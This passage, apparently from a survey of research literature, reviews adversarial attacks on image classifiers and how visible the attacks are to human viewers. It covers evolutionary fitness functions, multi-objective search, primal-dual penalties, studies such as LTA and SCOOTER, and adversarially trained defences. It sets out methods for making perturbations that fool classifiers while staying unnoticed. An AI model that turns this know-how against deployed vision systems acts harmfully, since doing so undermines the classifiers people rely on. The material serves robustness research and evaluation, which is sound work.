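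SCOOTER compares the ratings of altered images with the ratings of the ImageNet originals, so the flaws that remain in ImageNet after the cleaning become part of the standard for what looks normal. An attack that adds a yellow cast or the grain of an old camera might therefore pass on ImageNet but fail among photographs from a recent phone. But this comparison also works for drawings or virtual scenes, where no picture looks like a photograph.

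One drawback of this selection is that removing the edited pictures made the originals cleaner than ImageNet as a whole, so the standard represents only about 3,000 chosen photographs. The researchers also kept the photographs that their classifier classified most easily. This prevents an attack from getting credit for photographs the classifier would have misclassified anyway, but it probably forces attacks to make larger changes than they would need on typical photographs. The selection rules also don't balance smooth and textured scenes.

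### The number of classes

A classifier with more classes has more boundaries between labels, so a small change might be more likely to cross one. Sun and colleagues trained networks on growing numbers of classes from three datasets of small images, and the networks with more classes were generally easier to fool. But each added class also brought more training images, which can itself affect the result. Using handwritten digits, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, kept the total number of training images constant and still found that networks with fewer classes were harder to fool.

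Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, ran a better-controlled test on CIFAR-10. They kept all the training pictures but merged some classes into a single "other" class, which gave networks with two to ten labels. They counted an attack as successful only if it moved a picture into or out of one chosen class, so that extra labels didn't give the attacker more ways to succeed. They repeated this with 20 random orderings of the classes. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were clearly harder to fool.

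These experiments stop at ten classes. They suggest that ImageNet's 1,000 classes may help the attacker, but Qian and colleagues' results barely changed between six and ten, so the effect may level off. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet doesn't settle this, because the size and subject of the pictures also differ. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), SimBA, an attack that tries small random steps, needed more noise when there were fewer classes. Two other attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, needed smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, but that could be because a total distance such as L2 grows with the number of pixels.

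The choice of classes also affects the results of a test. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the same classes tend to be the easiest to attack whatever the attack or defence, and that classes fall into groups that are easily confused with one another. Qian and colleagues mention that cats are easier to attack than airplanes. In the evolutionary attack on VGG-16, however, one of the quickest runs started from an airplane, so a single picture can be a poor guide to its class. A test needs enough classes that the result doesn't depend on which ones were chosen, with enough pictures of each to show how easy that class typically is to attack.

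### The amount of training data

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures. They trained networks on increasingly large parts of three datasets, adding artificial pictures from a generative network once they had used all the real ones. As the training set grew, the networks first became easier to fool and then harder. The turning point came earliest for handwritten digits and latest for CIFAR-10, the most complex of the three. With the largest training sets, the networks resisted nearly all the attacks.

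The researchers take this as real resistance, but it could also be an effect of the gradients, which they found shrank towards zero as the networks became more certain of their answers. An attack that follows the gradient can then fail even if a small change would fool the network. The CW attack was less affected at first, but resistance to it also rose eventually, which supports the researchers' interpretation. They didn't try an attack that works without gradients.

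CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class and ImageNet about 1,200, but ImageNet's pictures are larger and its classes harder to tell apart. Nobody can tell from Sun and colleagues' curves whether an ImageNet classifier has passed the turning point. Researchers should therefore report what their classifier was trained on, because the same attack may need a larger or smaller change to the image to fool a network trained on different data.

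### Collections of human ratings

Besides photographs, a test dataset needs stored human answers linked to individual pictures, so that researchers can check a new metric or reanalyse an old result without recruiting viewers again. Many image collections lack these answers. *RAID* (2025), a public set of adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, instead comes with LPIPS and SSIM scores, which average 0.09 and 0.85 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The paper doesn't call the changes imperceptible, because such scores only measure distortion.

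SCOOTER's public release has about 3,000 originals, 7,000 altered pictures and more than 34,000 ratings. The ratings are split equally between originals and altered pictures, which gives nearly six per original but only about 2.5 per altered picture. Ratings of altered pictures had a standard deviation of 1.17, so the average rating for one altered picture has a standard error of up to about 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2. Lowering that to 0.2 would take about 34 ratings per picture, so the roughly 17,000 ratings of altered pictures would have covered only about 500 of them. Collecting more ratings on fewer pictures would be better for testing whether a metric can rank individual pictures, but SCOOTER's design is better for comparing whole attacks.

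The release has the same limits as the SCOOTER experiments, so it provides little evidence about faint grain or side-by-side comparison. Part of the altered data from the CIFAR-10 paper with three human judges is online as a quiz. The quiz could add more answers, but it is about labels, so it tests only whether people give the altered images the same labels as the originals.

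## The trade-off between fooling the classifier and staying invisible

An exact copy of a photograph is invisible as an attack, but the classifier gives it the same label as the original. Invisible attacks can work only because real classifiers react to changes that people can't see. If a classifier could distinguish only the images that people can tell apart, it would give the original and an invisibly altered version the same label.

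The range of strengths that fool the classifier without people noticing differs from picture to picture. Suppose an attacker takes one pattern of changes and gradually increases its strength. If the label flips at 2 steps out of 255 and people start to notice the pattern at 4, any strength in between gives an invisible attack. If the picture is mostly clear sky and people notice the pattern at 1 step, before the label flips, the attacker has to look for another pattern. A more demanding goal, such as a particular wrong label, requires a stronger change and so narrows the range.

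### The smallest possible change

Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so an attacker can't change a pixel value by less than one step. This limit affects the attack's success more than its visibility, because most programs compute the perturbation in fractions of a step and round it at the end. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examined 35 methods and found that almost all of them work this way. After rounding, the classifier may again give the image its original label.

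*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding makes almost no difference to attacks with large changes. But an attack that looks for the smallest change usually stops just past the border between two labels, and rounding can push the image back across it. The undefended ResNet-50 that needed a typical change of only 0.33 steps on large food photographs is an extreme case, because most of the changes would be smaller than half a step and round to zero.

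*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the CW attack, repairs the damage from rounding with a second search that changes one pixel value at a time in whole steps until the attack works again. This search never failed for the attacks in that paper. The evolutionary algorithm's pixel operator doesn't need it because it moves values in whole steps from the start.

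### One score for two goals

In 2020, Chitic and colleagues used the fitness function A · p − B · d, where p is the target-class probability and d is the sum of the squared pixel changes. With a larger B, the probability must rise further to offset the same increase in d.

The weights and candidates in the example below are invented, but the starting probability is the one VGG-16 gave to "horse" for the dog picture in the 2020 experiment. B is 0.000005 throughout.

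| Candidate | Probability of "horse" | Distance d | Fitness with A = 10,000 | Fitness with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.000006 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.000006 |
| Every value changed by 1 | 0.00002 | 3,072 | 0.18 | −0.015 |
| Every value changed by 5 | 0.90 | 76,800 | 8,999.6 | 0.52 |
| Every value changed by 6 | 0.95 | 110,592 | 9,499.4 | 0.40 |

With A at 1 from the start, the slightly altered image scores worse than the untouched copy, so selection favours the copy. The search would probably never reach the image with changes of 5, although that image has the highest fitness in the column. With A at 10,000 throughout, the search moves away from the original but then picks the noisiest image, because distance hardly affects fitness. The weights therefore have to favour the probability early and the distance later.

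The weights used by Chitic and colleagues depend on each candidate's progress, although the paper describes this as giving different generations different priorities. The rule for A changes when the target probability passes 0.001 and again at 0.01, and B depends on the distance. The run also stops as soon as the fittest image reaches a target probability of 0.95, so no later generations can remove noise from a successful image.

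In the flat scenario, where all ten classes must end up about equally likely, the weights stay constant at 1 for flatness and 10⁻⁸ for distance. The distance weight is small but still matters, because changing every value by 6 would add 0.0011 to the penalty, and the run stops when the total penalty falls to 0.001. Chitic and colleagues write that they let the runs continue until they had achieved both goals "with no compromise on either side", but adding the two penalties always allows a lower one to offset a higher one. The final flatness penalty was 0.000001 for the deer picture, so nearly all of its remaining penalty must have come from distance. For the airplane picture, the flatness penalty was about 0.001, which left almost nothing for distance.

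*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) ranks every image that fools the classifier ahead of every image that doesn't, then ranks the images within each group by their distance from the original. Its fitness function therefore needs no weight to balance the two goals. However, until a candidate is misclassified, selection favours the images closest to the original, which does not help the search reach the decision boundary.

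Another version of the method replaces the distance metric with a person's judgement. The program discards the candidates that still get the original label and shows the rest to a user, who picks those most similar to the original. This prevents the search from exploiting the faults of a metric. But the user can only choose from the images shown, and even the most similar may be easy to tell from the original.

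### Keeping several compromises

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a search could reach three images: the untouched copy, one with a target probability of 0.40 at a distance of 60, and one with 0.95 at a distance of 100. If the penalty per unit of distance is below 0.0095, the last image has the highest score, and if it is above 0.0095, the copy does. The image with 0.40 never has the highest score, whatever the penalty. It could still be the one the attacker needs, if 0.40 is enough to make the target the top label and people start to notice changes at a distance of 80.

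Multi-objective search keeps the two goals separate. One image dominates another if it is better on one goal and no worse on the other. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises. The attacker chooses from this set after the search. All three images in the example are on the front.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, extended the TU Delft attack that changes a list of pixels. The first goal is to close the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels and, once the label has flipped, to raise the probability of the wrong label. The second goal is to change as few pixels as possible. They compared a search that pursues only the first goal with four multi-objective methods, on 150 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers, with ten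 runs of each combination.

The single-objective search was the fastest and fooled the classifiers most reliably. NSGA-II, a multi-objective method, changed the fewest pixels. It keeps undominated candidates first and, among equally ranked ones, favours those in sparsely filled parts of the front. MOEA/D, another multi-objective method, matched the single-objective search's median success rate of 100% but changed far more pixels than any other method, so a search that returns a set of compromises doesn't necessarily return good ones.

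Bartlett and colleagues then cleaned up the finished images. Their program picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in stages, as long as the label stays wrong. For one photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, this had a dramatic effect:

| Search | Pixels changed before | Pixels changed after | Total colour difference before | Total colour difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
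| Single-objective | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 |

MOEA/D had altered about 12% of the picture, and nearly all of that change was unnecessary. One photograph isn't enough to tell how common this is, but the clean-up also reduced the changes made by every method in the wider test. So a search can make the trade-off look much worse than it is.

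Bartlett and colleagues didn't test their images on people. They assume that the changes are visible but too small to alter what the picture shows, so the image keeps its original label. The number of changed pixels is also a poor measure of visibility here, because the search tends to turn pixels black. They suggest adding the size of the colour change as a third goal for the search.

### A penalty that follows the largest changes

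The method of Dai and colleagues still uses a weighted sum, but one that works on top of existing gradient attacks. An ordinary attack with a limit of ε treats all perturbations within the limit as equally good, so many values end up at exactly +ε or −ε. Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the largest change, so the attack minimises

−J(δ) + λ · max|δᵢ|, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where J is the classifier's loss and λ is the weight of the penalty.

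Handling the limit and the penalty in one step is awkward, so they rewrite the penalty as a contest. An opponent assigns the pixel values weights zᵢ, whose absolute values add up to at most λ, and tries to make the sum of δᵢ · zᵢ as large as possible. The best strategy is to put all the weight on the largest change, which gives λ · max|δᵢ|, the original penalty. The method is called primal-dual because the perturbation is the "primal" variable and the opponent's weights are the "dual" one.

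The program alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weights. It first moves the perturbation in the direction chosen by the underlying attack, minus the current weights, and clips the result to the limit. It then raises the weights where the changes are large and shrinks all the weights to fit the budget, which leaves weight mainly on the largest changes. Changes that stay near the limit are therefore penalized more and more, while small changes are barely penalized.

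At an ε of 16/255, this lowered LPIPS by an average of 17% across seven attacks. Success rates rose slightly for six of them and fell by 0.44 percentage points for the seventh, OPS, which had started at 96.1%. The largest change usually still equalled ε. Dai and colleagues suggest that LPIPS fell because fewer values were at the limit, which would reduce the speckle. A trade-off remains, because the success rate collapses when the weight λ is too large.

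### Asking more of the attack

Once the label has flipped, reaching a high probability for the wrong label seems to take relatively few extra generations. When the 2020 algorithm turned the dog into a "horse", it took 26 generations to reach a probability of 0.5, 32 to reach 0.90 and 34 to reach 0.95. With SSIM as the similarity measure, the figures were 21, 24 and 25. These figures measure time, but Chitic and colleagues don't give the distance from the original at each stage. Choosing the wrong label in advance has a larger effect, and often nearly doubled the typical change in the experiments on image size.

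Fooling classifiers that the attacker has never queried is harder. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a short code and decodes it again. Its attack, LTA, alters the code until the decoded picture fools a substitute network. At each step it tests randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the change doesn't depend on one way of preparing the picture. It also smooths the change to the code every ten steps. The resulting perturbations are broad and smooth, whereas those of most gradient attacks are fine-grained.

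They also ran a small study in which eight viewers saw one picture at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The pictures were 50 untouched photographs and 50 modified by each of four attacks. The table gives the success rate averaged over nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50 used as the substitute, and d′ calculated from the viewers' answers.

| Pictures | Success rate | Judged original | d′ |
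|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 57.0% | 1.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 19.2% | 2.2 |
| LTA | 89.9% | 19.0% | 2.3 |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 11.5% | 2.6 |

Shaar and colleagues plot attack success against the share of pictures that viewers judged original, and they interpret the result as a trade-off in which DiffAttack succeeds less often than LTA but is harder to spot. They consider the study suggestive rather than definitive because it had so few viewers. They also give 50% as the chance level, which makes DiffAttack's 57% look better than it is. Viewers judged about 91.5% of the untouched photographs original, so an undetectable attack would score about the same.

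GI-FGSM, a refinement of the fast gradient sign method, fooled the classifiers about as often as DiffAttack, but viewers spotted its images about as easily as LTA's. So a more visible attack doesn't always fool classifiers much more often.

LTA also penalises changes above its limit of 16/255 but doesn't forbid them. If every value had stayed within 16 steps, the PSNR would have been at least 24.05, but LTA's average was 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps. Compressing and decoding a picture without any attack gave a PSNR of 25.98, or about 13 steps. This probably explains why varying the limit from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected the success rate. P2FA's typical change was smaller, at about 11 or 12 steps, yet viewers spotted it slightly more often than LTA's.

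Within LTA, the trade-off is clear, though only in the metrics. Stronger smoothing reduced the average success rate from 97.8% to 82.3% and brought the pictures closer to the originals on LPIPS and FID. Running the attack for more steps raised the success rate but worsened these scores.

This is compatible with the results of Fazlija and colleagues, who found no link between people's ratings of a picture and the number of other classifiers it fooled. They compared pictures made by the same attack at the same settings, whereas LTA's results show what happens when the attacker changes the settings to fool more classifiers.

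### Classifiers trained to resist

Training a classifier on adversarial images forces an attacker to alter an image more to fool it. On the food photographs used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, it made the typical change needed to fool ResNet-50 about five to six times as large. At 400×400 the change may still be too small for people to notice, but at 64×64 it reached 4.5 steps, close to the level at which viewers in the bird survey spotted more than half of the altered pictures.

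Viewers' reactions to DiffAttack point in the same direction. Shaar and colleagues used it against ordinary networks, and viewers mistook 57% of the resulting pictures for originals. SCOOTER used it against a hardened ResNet-50, and viewers rated the pictures, on average, between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". The studies used different questions and viewers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

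Attacks built on ordinary networks also succeed less often against resistant ones. LTA's average success rate fell from 89.9% to 57.6% against classifiers trained on adversarial images, and P2FA's fell from 83.4% to 44.8%. Defences that try to clean the picture before classifying it stopped LTA less well than they stopped the other attacks. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, LTA still succeeded 63.9% of the time against DiffPure, compared with 21.9% for P2FA. LTA's broad, smooth changes are harder for a program to separate from the picture than fine grain is, but people who viewed its images still noticed them.

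A resistant classifier can also make the attacker change what people see in the picture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports training a classifier that labelled 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks with an ε of 8/255. The paper estimates that people would label about 90% of the same attacked pictures correctly, because about 10% no longer fit their original label. By that estimate, which rests on only three participants, about 10 of every 26 pictures the classifier got wrong should not count as errors.

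The same paper cites a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that altered images fool people more easily if the attacker made them using a resistant network. The thought experiment would lead us to expect this, because as a classifier's errors become more like people's, an image that fools it is more likely to look different to people too. Resistant classifiers' errors are still far from matching people's, since most of the pictures that fool them keep their original label.

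### Whether the trade-off can be eased

Dai and colleagues argue that success and invisibility appear to conflict only because attacks are compared at the same ε. At 16/255, PGD, a basic gradient attack, has a lower (better) LPIPS than stronger attacks but succeeds only 32% of the time. When they varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks reached 32% at a much smaller ε, where they scored better than PGD on the reported metrics. With a different substitute network, their improved version of OPS had an LPIPS of 0.042 at a success rate of about 63%, while three attacks designed to be stealthy scored between 0.156 and 0.320.

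Any single attack still faces the trade-off, although the argument is right about comparisons between attacks. On each of Dai and colleagues' curves, the attacker gets a higher success rate by accepting a larger and more visible change. A better attack shifts the whole curve, so it reaches the same success rate with a smaller change. The improvement may also be smaller for people than for the metrics, because Dai and colleagues did not test human viewers.

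The evidence from human viewers that better methods can ease the trade-off is more limited. In Shaar and colleagues' study, LTA was about as visible as GI-FGSM but succeeded 38 percentage points more often. If each viewer judged all 50 pictures, the difference in visibility between the two amounts to about one answer in 400. In the picking task in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the choice of method likewise affected what people noticed, even at the same ε.

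The most favourable result for black-box attacks is that people gave pictures altered by SimBA-DCT very similar ratings to unaltered ones (Panebianco et al., 2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?*). SimBA-DCT is a version of SimBA that adds wave patterns instead of changing single pixels. Panebianco et al. tested several black-box attacks, with changes of up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 12 steps. The wording of their question could bias the ratings by suggesting that certain pictures had been maliciously edited. To reduce this bias, they used the same randomly drawn originals for every attack.

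SimBA-DCT was also one of the two attacks in the study that needed the fewest queries, so an efficient attack doesn't have to look worse to people. But Panebianco et al. also say that its high detectability undermines this advantage. That seems to contradict the ratings unless they mean detection by software, which they also tested by training classifiers to recognise altered pictures from their frequency patterns. Similar ratings are also weaker evidence than an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. They bear on the claim that the altered pictures raise no suspicion, but not on whether people could pick out an altered picture beside its original.
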